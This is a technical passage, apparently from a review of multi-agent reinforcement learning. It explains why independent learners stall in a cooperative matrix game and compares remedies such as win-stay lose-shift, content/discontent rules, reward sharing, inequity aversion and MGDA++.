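A return of 175 means a reward of 7 in every round. Only the best cell gives a reward above 7, so at least one of IQL's five runs must have found it for the average to reach 195. The confidence interval around that average was wide, at ±68. Zhao and colleagues also tried two methods that add more general exploration, and each scored 175 and 50. Trying more actions is therefore not enough if the agents still learn from averages.

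Results for some algorithms depend on the setup. Christianos and colleagues found that MAPPO reached an optimum in the penalty game with *k* = −100, unlike in the other two studies, but not in the climbing game. They do not explain the difference. Of their methods, only Pareto-AC reached an optimum in the penalty game and in both the two-agent and three-agent climbing games.

Friends Q-learning, an older method that also assumes helpful partners, solved both climbing games but not the penalty game. Its agents sometimes chose different optima and received −100. Pareto-AC avoided this because each actor gradually commits to one action, and the experience it learns from reflects what its partner is doing.

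*Optimistic Value Instructors for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses optimism to guide QMIX, a method that combines the agents' separate values into one value for the team. In its test game, matching on the first action gives a reward of 8, and matching on the second or third gives 6. If only one player chooses the first action, both receive −12. Against a random partner, the first action averages about −5.3 and the others −2. QMIX settled on 6, but reached 8 when each agent had an extra optimistic value function.

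Researchers still use these small games. *QSIM* (2026) tests whether agents can move from a payoff of 7 to one of 11 in the climbing game, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes both the climbing and the penalty game. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many methods with leading results on larger benchmarks, such as StarCraft battles and simulated football, can do worse than standard baselines on other fully cooperative tasks.

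Some newer methods try to stop agents from committing too early, without assuming a perfect partner. In *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Jo, Lee and Han keep several high-value actions available so that agents can switch when the best one changes during training. Their method outperformed a range of other methods on difficult cooperative benchmarks.

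Hu, Cui and colleagues, in *Beyond Monotonicity* (2026), instead removed QMIX's requirement that the team's value never fall when one agent's value rises. With ε-greedy exploration, the unrestricted version found the best reward of 12 in two matrix games where ordinary QMIX settled on 0 in one and 10 in the other. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, learning moves away from suboptimal joint actions. The proof assumes that the game has a single best joint action and that each agent always has a single greedy action, so it does not cover ties.

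## Rules that use only an agent's own reward and still reach the good outcome

The learners described so far estimate the value of each of their own actions and favour the better one. Optimism and extra exploration only change how the learners make these estimates, so the tie in Le and Ta's game remains. Psychologists had studied people playing the same game since the 1950s, and some pairs reached the good outcome without knowing that anyone else was playing.

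*Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) traces this research to Sidowski's doctoral work on reward and punishment. Two people sat in separate rooms, each with a display of points and two buttons, one that gave the other person points and one that gave them an electric shock. Neither knew that the other existed. Over many rounds, pairs generally moved towards rewarding each other. In 1957 Sidowski told some participants that another person controlled their points and shocks, but this did not make them more generous.

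In 1959, Thibaut and Kelley named the game mutual fate control and proposed win-stay, lose-shift as an explanation. Under this rule, a player repeats an action that brought a good payoff and switches after a bad one.

### Two players who switch after a bad payoff

In Le and Ta's game, suppose Player 1 counts a reward of 1 as good, Player 2 counts a reward of 2 as good, and both count 0 as bad. The starting actions are arbitrary.

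| Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 and after |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | (A, A) | (A, A) |
| (B, B) | (A, A) | (A, A) |
| (A, B) | (B, B) | (A, A) |
| (B, A) | (B, B) | (A, A) |

From (B, B), both players get nothing, so both switch to A. From (A, B), Player 1 gets nothing and switches to B, while Player 2 gets 2 and keeps playing B. This puts them at (B, B), and they move to (A, A) in the next round, where both get their reward and neither switches again. The players therefore reach the best outcome by the third round from any start.

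The rule does not use the action labels, so it works equally well in all four versions of the game from the section on own rewards. The average chance of one in four found there does not apply, because these players respond to the payoff itself. A is not better than B for Player 1, and Player 1 never learns that it is.

However, each player needs a threshold that separates its good payoffs from its bad ones. If every payoff rose by 5 and the threshold stayed at 0.5, every result would count as good and the pair would stay wherever it started. If the threshold were above the highest payoff, both players would switch in every round. Adding the same amount to every payoff does not affect an action-value learner, which is also why it cannot distinguish (A, A) from (B, B).

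Players using win-stay, lose-shift still reach (A, A) when helping slightly reduces a player's own reward. If playing A reduces it by 0.1, for example, a threshold of 0.5 still divides each player's payoffs in the same way. Own-reward learners with accurate values end up at (B, B) in that game.

With more than two actions, a player has to choose which one to switch to. Suppose each player has three actions, one of them generous, and after a bad payoff switches at random to one of the two it didn't just use. Two players who start with ungenerous actions then need six more rounds on average to reach mutual reward. With six actions each, they need 33.

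The pair recovers from mistakes. If Player 2 plays B by accident at (A, A), both players play B in the next round and A in the round after that. When each player independently plays the wrong action 1% of the time, the pair spends about 96% of all rounds at (A, A). At a 10% error rate, it spends 67% of rounds there.

### Alternating moves and larger groups

The rule depends on both players moving at once. Suppose instead that they take turns, each seeing the effect of the other's latest move before choosing. Player 1 plays A and Player 2 plays B.

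1. Player 1 gets nothing and switches to B.
2. Player 2 gets nothing and switches to A.
3. Player 1 gets its reward and repeats B.
4. Player 2 gets nothing and switches to B.
5. Player 1 gets nothing and switches to A.
6. Player 2 gets its reward and repeats B, which brings the pair back to where it began.

The cycle lasts three rounds, and each player gets its reward once per cycle. Every start except (A, A) leads into it, so from a random start the expected total reward is 1.5 per round, the same as from tossing coins. Tossing a coin after a bad payoff, instead of always switching, does not help either. A pair can enter (A, A) only if one player switches to A just after its partner has played A, but at that point the player has just got its reward and does not switch.

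Experiments support this. Kelley and colleagues found in 1962 that pairs learned to reward each other when they chose simultaneously but not when they took turns, according to *Learning under minimal information* (Mitropoulos, 2000).

Larger groups cause a different problem. Put the players in a ring, where each one's reward depends only on the player before it. With four players, of whom only the first starts with B, the rule produces

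(B, A, A, A) → (B, B, A, A) → (B, A, B, A) → (B, B, B, B) → (A, A, A, A).

With three players and the same kind of start, it produces

(B, A, A) → (B, B, A) → (B, A, B) → (A, B, B) → (B, B, A),

and the last three patterns repeat for ever. Two players out of three are ungenerous in every one of them.

Coleman, Colman and Thomas proved the general result in 1990, and Colman and colleagues summarise it. A ring reaches full mutual reward from every start only if the number of players is a power of two. An odd-sized ring reaches it only if all the players make the same first choice, which has a probability of 1/4 for three players and 1/64 for seven. Other even sizes fall in between, with 4 of the 64 possible starts working for six players.

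Rings of every size eventually reach mutual reward if players choose their next action by coin toss after a bad payoff and always repeat their action after a good one. Any player who plays B leaves its successor unrewarded and tossing a coin, so the group cannot settle until everyone plays A. This rule is slower than strict switching even for a pair, which takes eight rounds on average from (B, B) instead of one.

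### Reinforcement without switching

A rule can use the size of the reward and still fail to reach the good outcome. Alvin Roth and Ido Erev's model of reinforcement learning, which economists have used to predict how people play simple games, gives each action a score called a propensity. After every round, the model multiplies all of a player's propensities by a forgetting factor φ and adds the payoff to the propensity of the action just played. The player then chooses each action with a probability equal to its share of the total propensity.

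Mitropoulos had pairs of such players play a mutual fate control game with payoffs of 0 and 1, running 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each value of φ. In his paper, B is the generous action. The table gives the percentage of runs in which both players ended up almost always generous and the percentage in which both ended up almost never generous.

| Forgetting factor φ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
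|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both generous | 3.6 | 17.0 | 32.6 | 32.1 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| Neither generous | 33.8 | 32.0 | 33.4 | 30.8 | 18.2 | 16.3 |

In the remaining runs, one player was generous and the other was not, or at least one player kept mixing its actions. At φ = 1 the players never fully settled, and Mitropoulos used broader categories there. The pair reached the efficient cell in no more than about a third of runs at any setting.

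This follows from the update rule. When neither player is generous, both receive 0, so each player's two propensities shrink by the same factor. Their shares do not change, so the update does not make the players more likely to leave the worst cell. A player who gets a reward while being ungenerous also becomes more likely to be ungenerous again. The model has the "win-stay" half of the earlier rule but no equivalent of "lose-shift".

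### What people do

People do worse than strict win-stay, lose-shift and somewhat better than chance. Reviews of the early experiments agree that about 75% of choices were eventually generous, but Mitropoulos says this took 100 rounds and Colman and colleagues say 200. Rounds are not strictly comparable between experiments, because participants in the earliest studies could press whenever they liked and make several hundred presses within five minutes.

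Mitropoulos also doubts that those participants were unaware of each other, since the timing of the responses could have revealed the other person. Colman and colleagues note that early researchers interviewed their participants afterwards and that none had guessed. To remove the timing clue in their own first experiment, Colman and colleagues used networked computers with random delays. The 85 participants made 200 choices each and earned 5 pence or nothing per round. Nobody's answers to a questionnaire afterwards suggested that they had guessed another person was involved.

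| Share of generous choices | Rounds 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 57% | 59% | 65% | 67% |
| Groups of three | 50% | 53% | 49% | 51% |
| Groups of four | 50% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| Groups of six | 55% | 56% | 58% | 56% |

The modest increase for pairs narrowly missed statistical significance in a comparison of the four blocks of rounds but was significant in a time-series analysis. Groups of three and four stayed close to 50%, and the higher figure for groups of six comes partly from one unusually successful group.

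Groups of four should have learned quickly if people had followed the rule strictly, but Colman and colleagues found that people followed only the half that says to repeat a rewarded choice. In pairs, the share of players who switched after a reward fell from 29% in the first 50 rounds to 16% in the last 50. After a round without a reward, players in groups of all sizes repeated their choice about half the time.

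These errors hurt larger groups more because returning to mutual reward takes longer. Suppose players deviate from the rule 20% of the time after a reward and 50% of the time after no reward. If one player is ungenerous, a pair has a 10% chance of following the rule correctly until mutual reward returns, and a group of four has a 0.04% chance. Simulations that started with these error rates and halved them every 200 rounds gave 54%, 58%, 62% and 67% for pairs and about 50% for groups of four. Colman and colleagues chose the error rates to fit the data, so the close match for pairs is weak evidence for the model. Its prediction, with the same rates, that groups of four don't learn is better evidence.

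Three further experiments tried to make the task easier.

- Telling people that their computers were linked did not help. Pairs made 60% generous choices in the last 50 rounds, compared with 67% for the uninformed pairs.
- With a discussion after every ten rounds, pairs reached 80% by the end of 50 rounds. Two of the five groups of three cooperated perfectly in the final ten rounds, after the experimenter had told them that their choices affected each other.
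- Groups of three and four that stood to win £1 or lose 50 pence in each round still showed no clear learning over 50 rounds.

Mitropoulos's experiment gives less support to win-stay, lose-shift. He told 17 pairs that they were playing a game with a fixed partner and that payoffs were 0 or 1, but he did not show them the payoff table. After 100 rounds, seven pairs had settled on mutual reward, five of them by the ninth round. The overall share of generous choices rose from about 54% to 66%, but the pairs that did not coordinate showed no significant upward trend. In those pairs, players switched after 37% of good payoffs and 42% of bad ones, so the payoff hardly affected whether they switched. Mitropoulos concluded that these players were searching for patterns.

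Sudden insight plausibly explains why some pairs coordinate within nine rounds, especially when they know they have a partner. Slow learning in people who don't suspect they have a partner is harder to explain without something like win-stay, lose-shift. These findings don't show how an artificial agent should learn, but the uninformed pairs show that a learner's own payoffs alone can provide enough information to coordinate.

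### Content and discontent agents

In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) wanted a rule with a guarantee for any number of agents. They had wind farms in mind, where each turbine slows the wind for those behind it in ways nobody can model accurately. Their rule gives each agent a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood (content or discontent). All payoffs *u* lie between 0 and 1, ε is a small number that sets how often agents experiment, and *c* is a constant larger than the number of agents.

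- A content agent plays its benchmark action, except that with probability ε^*c* it tries a different one. If it plays the benchmark action and receives the benchmark payoff, nothing changes.
- If its action or its payoff differs from the benchmark, it stores the new action and payoff as its benchmark. It stays content with probability ε^(1−*u*) and otherwise becomes discontent.
- A discontent agent picks an action uniformly at random. It stores what it played and received, and becomes content with probability ε^(1−*u*).

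Agents therefore settle easily on high payoffs and rarely on low ones. In Le and Ta's game, with rewards scaled to 0.4 for Player 1 and 0.8 for Player 2 and ε = 0.01, a discontent player has a 40% chance of becoming content after receiving 0.8, 6% after 0.4 and 1% after 0. If two discontent players play a given cell, the chance that both become content is the product of their separate chances.

| Cell | Scaled payoffs | Chance that both become content |
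|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0.4, 0.8 | 2.5% |
| (A, B) | 0, 0.8 | 0.4% |
| (B, A) | 0.4, 0 | 0.06% |
| (B, B) | 0, 0 | 0.01% |

Multiplying the two players' separate chances of becoming content gives ε^(2−*W*), where *W* is the total payoff in the cell. The pair is therefore more likely to settle in a cell with a higher total, even though neither player can see that total. Once both players are content, they stay where they are until one of them experiments, which happens about once in 8,000 rounds with *c* = 2.1, whichever cell they are in. The partner's payoff then changes, the partner usually becomes discontent, and the search starts again. As a result, the pair spends most of its time in (A, A), where it settles most easily.

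Marden and colleagues proved that as ε approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time playing joint actions with the highest total payoff. These joint actions need not be Nash equilibria, so the guarantee also covers the Prisoner's Dilemma and the version of Le and Ta's game in which helping has a small cost.

The theorem requires the game to be interdependent, meaning that whatever the agents are currently doing, any group that leaves somebody out can change at least one outsider's payoff by changing its own actions. Le and Ta's matrix is interdependent because each player's action always decides the other's payoff.

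These rules can fail when help goes only one way. Suppose that one agent can open a door for another and that nothing the second agent does affects the first. The first agent's rewards are then the same in every round whether or not it helps, so no rule based only on those rewards, including win-stay, lose-shift, could discover which action is generous. The rules work in the matrix because the partner responds to an ungenerous act in a way that lowers the agent's own payoff.

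### Time, noise and uncooperative players

Marden and colleagues' theorem describes long-run behavior but not how long it takes to reach it. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback*, tested the rule on a random game with ten agents and two actions each. Even with the best value of ε they tried and ten billion steps, the agents spent a negligible fraction of the time at the optimum, and their average total payoff was about 11% below the maximum.

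Their alternative is faster but lets agents send each other one bit per round. All agents first play at random for a fixed number of rounds. After each of these rounds, each agent broadcasts a 1 with probability ε^(1−*u*) and a 0 otherwise. If every agent sends a 1, each adds one to a counter for the action it just played. After the random phase, each agent commits to its action with the highest count. The expected total loss, compared with always playing the best joint action, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

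The guarantee requires a single best joint action and a small enough ε. In Le and Ta's game with the scaled payoffs, ε must be below 1/32. At ε = 0.03, about 76% of the rounds in which both players send a 1 are at (A, A). Because the partner's bit summarizes the partner's reward, this method no longer relies on an agent's own reward alone.

Other work has adapted the original rule without adding communication. A content agent reacts to any change in its payoff, so random noise would keep making it discontent. Ramesh, Schmitt and Lygeros (2018), in *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances*, made agents ignore payoff changes smaller than the largest the noise can cause, and proved a similar guarantee. The guarantee requires that agents can affect each other's payoffs by more than the noise does. Bistritz and Leshem (2018), in *Game of Thrones*, modified the rule for players who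 choose among radio channels and get nothing if they pick the same one as another player. This game is not interdependent, since other players cannot change the payoffs of two that have collided. The players still find the best allocation using only their own actions and rewards, and their total loss grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of time. Interdependence is therefore not necessary in every game, although the method was designed for this one.

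All these guarantees assume that everyone follows the rule. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) examines what happens when one player doesn't. If that player acts at random, the others never settle. If it always plays the same action, it can break interdependence among the rest. In Le and Ta's game, if Player 1 always plays A, the tie returns because Player 2 receives 0.8 for either action. Player 2 is then equally likely to settle on each, so Player 1 gets no reward half the time, even though it is being as generous as it can.

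Shah and Marden prove that no rule based only on an agent's own actions and payoffs can avoid this in every interdependent game. For a player who never changes its action, the proof uses two games in which that player's presence gives a second player the same payoffs in both. The second player's best action for the group differs between the games, so no such rule can choose correctly in both.

They also show that for any rule of this type that always maximises the total payoff, there is a game in which some player would gain by switching to a different rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player can exploit a partner who follows the content/discontent rule. Players have no such incentive in Le and Ta's game, because (A, A) already gives each of them its maximum reward, but a player who does switch has no reason to protect its partner's reward.

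### A partner that reacts

An ordinary Q-learner can also find the good outcome if its partner responds to what it does. Le and Ta's argument assumes a partner with a stable policy, but a stable policy can still make the partner's next action depend on the last round. Suppose Player 2 always follows win-stay, lose-shift and Player 1 is a Q-learner that remembers the last round.

Player 1 can tell from its last reward what Player 2 played, and its own last action determined whether Player 2 got a reward. Player 1 can therefore learn what Player 2 is about to do. Player 1's current action cannot change its current reward, but it does affect the next one, because Player 2 repeats its action if Player 1 plays A and switches if Player 1 plays B.

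With γ = 0.9, Player 1's correct Q-values are

| Player 2 is about to play | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.1 |
| B | 8.1 | 9 |

Player 1's best policy is to match the action Player 2 is about to play. If that action is A, matching it keeps Player 2 on A and earns Player 1 a reward of 1 in every round, or 10 in total. If it is B, neither player gets anything in that round, but Player 2 then switches to A. The pair therefore reaches (A, A) within two rounds. Because Player 2's rule never changes, this is an ordinary single-agent problem, and Q-learning converges to these values under the usual conditions.

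The better action's value is higher by exactly γ in both rows. If Player 1 ignores the future, γ is zero and the actions tie again. They also tie if Player 1 has no memory. If such a player chooses A with a fixed probability below 1, Player 2 plays A half the time in the long run, whatever Player 1 does in the current round, because Player 2 switches whenever Player 1 plays B.

The Q-learner in Le and Ta's game fails because it compares the values of its own actions when those actions do not affect its partner's behaviour. Seeing only its own reward is not the cause, since win-stay, lose-shift and the content/discontent rule also use only an agent's own reward and still reach the good outcome.

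Remembering the last round does not guarantee that a Q-learner will react to its partner. If neither of two Q-learners has learned to use this memory, each faces a partner that ignores its actions, and both face the tie again. Some reactions also lead away from the good outcome. Suppose Player 2 repeats its action after a bad payoff and switches after a good one. Player 1 then does best by playing B whenever Player 2 is about to play A, because Player 2 goes unrewarded and plays A again. The pair settles at (B, A), where Player 1 gets its full reward in every round and Player 2 gets nothing.

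## Ways to give each agent a reason to help

### A weight on the partner's reward

A designer can put the partner's reward into an agent's own training signal, so that nothing depends on how the partner reacts. In the simplest version, Player 1 learns from *r*₁ + *w r*₂ and Player 2 from *r*₂ + *w r*₁, where the weight *w* is a positive number. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) credits Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer with training agents on such a sum. With *w* = 0.1, Le and Ta's game becomes

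| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 1.2, 2.1 | 0.2, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 1, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Choosing A instead of B earns Player 1 an extra 2*w*, whatever Player 2 does, because it gives Player 2 a reward of 2. Player 2 gains only *w* from choosing A, because it gives Player 1 a reward of 1. With exact values, any positive *w* therefore makes (A, A) the only equilibrium, and it is strict. Greedy agents choose A, and the policy gradients are 2*w* for Player 1 and *w* for Player 2. In MADDPG, the designer can get the same effect by adding *w* times the slope of the partner's critic to each actor's update.

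With noisy estimates, the gap must be larger than the noise. For the earlier IQL agents, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a partner that plays A 70% of the time, a weight of *w* = 0.01 gives A the higher estimate only about 55% of the time for Player 1 and 51% for Player 2. Reaching 98% for both takes a weight of about 0.15 for Player 1 and 0.6 for Player 2. Player 2 needs four times as much because its own reward varies twice as much and its help is worth half as much. The noise shrinks as the players play A more often, since a partner that always plays A gives a constant reward.

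False credit also takes longer to correct when the weight is small. Suppose Player 1 always plays A, and Player 2 has learned to value B at 2 but still values A at 0. Player 2 must explore A 29 times at *w* = 0.1, or 51 times at *w* = 0.01, before its estimate for A overtakes its estimate for B. If it explores A in 5% of rounds, this takes about 600 rounds at the larger weight and 1,000 at the smaller.

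With an entropy bonus, the incentive to help must be even larger. At a temperature of 0.5 and *w* = 0.1, Player 1 ends up playing A 60% of the time and Player 2 55%, however long they train.

If helping costs *c*, A beats B by 2*w* − *c* for Player 1 and by *w* − *c* for Player 2, so both help only if the weight *w* is above *c*. If *w* is between *c*/2 and *c*, only Player 1 helps. For example, with *c* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.07, the pair settles at (A, B). Their total reward is higher than that of two own-reward learners, who would each end up with nothing, but Player 1 loses 0.1 in every round.

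### How much reward to share

Researchers have formulated this idea in several ways, which for two players all amount to choosing *w*. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) mixes an agent's own reward with the group's total. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), agents agree in advance to hand over a fixed share of their rewards.

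| Scheme | Player 1 learns from | Equivalent *w* | Both help at *c* = 0.1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the partner | *r*₁ + *w r*₂ | *w* | *w* is above 0.1 |
| Ivanov and colleagues | (1 − λ)*r*₁ + λ(*r*₁ + *r*₂) | λ | λ is above 0.1 |
| Roesch and colleagues | *r*₁ + α(*r*₁ + *r*₂) | α/(1 + α) | α is above 0.11 |
| Willis and colleagues | *s r*₁ + (1 − *s*)*r*₂ | (1 − *s*)/*s* | *s* is below 0.91 |

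In the last scheme, *s* is the share of its own reward that an agent keeps. The game's self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while the good action remains each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. At a cost of 0.1, each agent can keep almost 91%. At zero cost, agents can keep any share below 100%, so there is no smallest transfer.

Transfers differ from a built-in concern for others because the agents only move existing reward around. Willis and colleagues object that when an agent's reward is adjusted, it is often unclear where the extra reward comes from, and that self-interested agents with different owners may have no reason to accept the adjustment. Both players can gain from a transfer contract. If both keep 90% of their own reward and reach (A, A), Player 1 receives 1.1 and Player 2 receives 1.9. Without a contract, they would average 0.5 and 1 if each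 broke the tie by coin toss. Somebody has to enforce the contract, and the 2023 paper leaves this to existing methods.

Larger games can require much more sharing. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) first trained agents selfishly, then gradually raised the share of reward they exchanged. In one seven-agent game, the group's reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33% of their own reward and 540 when they kept 29%. Keeping 29% is the same as putting a weight of 0.4 on each of the other six agents' rewards. Agents in these games give up some of their own reward to help the group, so the figures are of little use for judging ties. Still, a weight that is tiny but large enough for the matrix game could easily be too small for a richer task.

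### One reward for the whole team

Setting *w* to 1 gives both players the sum of the two rewards. Player 1's action adds 2 to this sum for A and 0 for B, and Player 2's adds 1 for A and 0 for B, regardless of what the other player does. Value decomposition networks, which estimate a team's value as a sum of one number per agent, can therefore represent the game without error. QMIX can too, since a sum is one of the combinations it allows. Each agent then picks the action with the highest number, and the pair reaches (A, A). The penalty and climbing games are harder for these methods because the value of one agent's action in those games depends heavily on its partner's.

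The main drawback of a team reward is that an agent can't easily tell how much of it came from its own action. Suppose agents stand in a ring, each receives 1 if its left-hand neighbour is generous, and all but one toss coins to decide whether to be generous. The team reward is the number of generous agents. The remaining agent's choice changes this reward by 1, while the other agents' choices vary it with a standard deviation of 0.5 in a pair, 1.5 in a group of ten and 5 in a group of 101. For the measured difference between its two actions to reach twice its standard error, the agent must try each action about 2 times in the pair, 18 in the group of ten and 200 in the group of 101. If the agent's reward included only its own payoff and that of the neighbour it can help, the number of tries needed would not grow with the group.

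COMA, described earlier, removes this noise. Its comparison for Player 1 cancels everything that Player 2 contributed and leaves twice the difference between Player 1's action and Player 1's average action.

Ivanov and colleagues' method, BAROCCO, trains two estimates for each agent, one of its own return and one of its contribution to the group's return, using QMIX or COMA for the second. The agent acts on a weighted mix of the two. In Le and Ta's game, the first estimate would be tied and the second would be higher for A, so the agent would choose A with any positive weight on the second.

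In *Clean Up*, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if some agent cleans a river for no reward. A team reward can divide the agents into eaters and cleaners. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, trained seven agents on the sum of their returns. Only two learned to harvest, and the group ate about 40 apples per episode. Trained instead on the sum of the logarithms of their returns, which gives more weight to agents with low returns, the group ate about 120 and shared them fairly evenly. Xu and colleagues attribute the first result to the weak link between an agent's action and the reward it receives. But they used short training runs and acknowledge that newer algorithms might do better with the plain sum.

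A summed reward does not always reduce the total. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained five agents, each on its own reward plus a term that rises with the others' average outcome. The group ate 1,530 apples per episode, more than any other group in the comparison, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. This trade-off between the total and how it is divided does not arise in Le and Ta's game, where (A, A) gives each player its highest possible reward.

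### Fairness can bring the tie back, or worse

Some ways of combining rewards leave the tie in place. If the designer trains both players on the smaller of their two rewards, the rewards in the four cells become 1, 0, 0 and 0, as in the sofa game, so the players can still get stuck at (B, B). Ivanov and colleagues recommend taking the minimum of the long-run returns instead, because taking it at each step requires the rewards to be fair at every step. In the matrix, the minimum of the returns is the smaller of *q* and 2*p*. Whenever *q* is smaller, Player 1's action doesn't affect it, so Player 1 faces a tie again.

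Inequity aversion, which Mohamed and colleagues also tested, can do more damage. It lowers an agent's reward by α times how far it is behind its partner, or β times how far it is ahead (for example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25).

- If Player 2 plays A, Player 1 gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from A, because it ends up behind by 1. B leaves it ahead by 1 and gives it 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.
- If Player 2 plays B, Player 1 gets −1 from A and 0 from B.

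Player 1 therefore always does better with B. Once it plays B, Player 2 gets −0.5 from A and 0 from B, so the pair ends up at (B, B). The same happens whenever α is larger than β. In this game, Player 1 can avoid getting less than Player 2 only by lowering Player 2's payoff.

### Own reward first, partner's reward second

Giving a partner's reward any weight always puts some of an agent's own reward at risk. A designer can avoid this by ranking the agent's own reward above its partner's. The agent keeps one set of Q-values for its own return and another for its partner's. It finds the actions that are best for itself, then chooses the one among them that is best for its partner. In Le and Ta's game, Player 1's own Q-values are both *q*, so it keeps both actions. Its estimates of Player 2's reward are 2 for A and 0 for B, so it plays A. Player 2 does the same, and both reach their maximum.

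Estimated action values are almost never exactly equal, so an agent that required exact ties would almost never use the second ranking. The agent needs to treat actions as tied when their values differ by less than some tolerance. For the IQL agents above, Player 1 recognises its tie about 96% of the time with a tolerance of 0.3. Player 2's rewards are twice as large, so it needs a tolerance of 0.6.

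The tolerance is also the largest loss the agent will accept to help its partner, however much the partner gains. An agent with a tolerance of 0.3 gives up 0.2 to gain its partner 0.01, but refuses to give up 0.4 to gain its partner 2,000. An agent with a weight of 0.1 does the opposite in both cases. Small losses also add up over many steps. If an agent accepts a loss of up to 0.3 in every state and γ is 0.9, it can lose up to 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 in total. A tolerance is therefore safest where the agent loses nothing by helping, such as when it has already reached its goal and is waiting beside a door.

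Game theorists use a similar rule in leader-follower (Stackelberg) games. The leader commits to a policy, anticipating that the follower will see it and choose a best response. If there are several best responses, the usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower picks the one that is best for the leader. The standard justification is that the leader can usually change its policy slightly so that the follower strictly prefers that response.

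That justification fails in Le and Ta's game. If Player 1 leads and plays A with probability *p*, Player 2 gets 2*p* from either action, so Player 1 can't make it prefer one by changing *p*. Player 1 may get nothing unless Player 2 breaks the tie in its favour. If Player 2 does, Player 1 receives 1 whatever it does. Player 1 then has a tie too, and Player 2's reward depends on how Player 1 breaks it, so both players need the rule.

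### Following several gradients at once

Le and Ta's own remedy uses multi-objective optimisation, which searches for one set of parameters that does well on several goals, in this case each agent's return. In their version of MAPPO, the critic has a separate output for each agent's reward. Each actor computes a gradient for every agent's return, which is the direction to change the actor's parameters to raise that return. With ten agents, this makes 100 gradients per update.

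The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, combines an actor's gradients into one step. It considers every weighted average of them, a set known as their convex hull, and moves along the shortest vector in it. If this vector is not zero, a small enough step improves every goal. For two gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂, Fernnado, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, give the weight on *g*₁ as

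λ = (*g*₂ − *g*₁) · *g*₂ / ‖*g*₁ − *g*₂‖²

with any result below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1. The weight on *g*₂ is 1 − λ. For *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (0, 1), λ is 0.5 and the step is (0.5, 0.5), which improves both goals equally. If *g*₁ shrinks to (0.1, 0) because the first goal is nearly reached, λ rises to 0.99 and the step becomes about (0.1, 0.01). The second goal now improves 50 times more slowly than before, although its own gradient has not changed.

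In Le and Ta's game, the gradient of Player 1's own return with respect to *p* is 0, and the gradient of Player 2's return is 2. MGDA follows the shortest weighted average of the two, which is 0, so Player 1 does not move. Player 2 has gradients of 0 and 1, so it does not move either. Le and Ta prove more generally that adding an objective with a constant value to any problem makes every point weakly Pareto optimal, so MGDA stops wherever it starts. Player 1's own return is such an objective because it does not change with *p*.

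If one optimiser controlled both players, the result would be better but still poor. The gradients with respect to (*p*, *q*) would be (0, 1) for Player 1's return and (2, 0) for Player 2's, and the step would be (0.4, 0.8), which raises both returns at the same rate. A pair that started near (B, B) would improve until Player 1's return approached its maximum of 1 and its gradient vanished. Player 2's return would also be about 1, because Player 1 would be playing A only half the time. If Player 1 always played A, Player 2's return would be 2 and Player 1's would be no lower.

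### The two-variable test

Le and Ta illustrate this premature stop with two functions of two variables, both to be made as small as possible.

- F₁ = max(0, |*x*₁| − 5)² + *x*₂²
- F₂ = *x*₁² + max(0, |*x*₂| − 5)²

F₁ is zero on the *x*₁-axis from −5 to 5, and F₂ is zero on the *x*₂-axis from −5 to 5. Both are zero only at (0, 0), the only Pareto-optimal point. The weakly Pareto-optimal points are these two segments, which form a cross centered at (0, 0).

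At (4, 0), for example, F₁ is 0 and F₂ is 16. The gradient of F₁ is zero there, so MGDA stops, although moving *x*₁ to 0 would reduce F₂ to 0 and leave F₁ unchanged. In Le and Ta's runs, MGDA got stuck on the cross. Replacing plain gradient steps with the Adam optimiser did not help.

### MGDA++

Le and Ta's improved version, MGDA++, first discards every gradient whose length is at most a threshold ε, then applies MGDA to the rest, stopping if none are left. At (4, 0) it discards the gradient of F₁, follows that of F₂ and reaches (0, 0). In the matrix, each player discards its own zero gradient, keeps its partner's gradient of 2 and moves towards A. At an exact tie, MGDA++ therefore acts like the rule that puts the agent's own reward first and its partner's second.

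Like the tolerance in that rule, the threshold has side effects. Suppose each player has a single score, which a logistic function turns into its probability of playing A. The useful gradients are then 2*p*(1 − *p*) for Player 1 and *q*(1 − *q*) for Player 2. With ε = 0.05, the value Le and Ta used on most of their maps, Player 1 stops learning once *p* is above about 97% and Player 2 once *q* is above about 95%. Neither player learns if *p* starts below about 3% and *q* below about 5%, so a pair that begins almost certain to play B stays that way.

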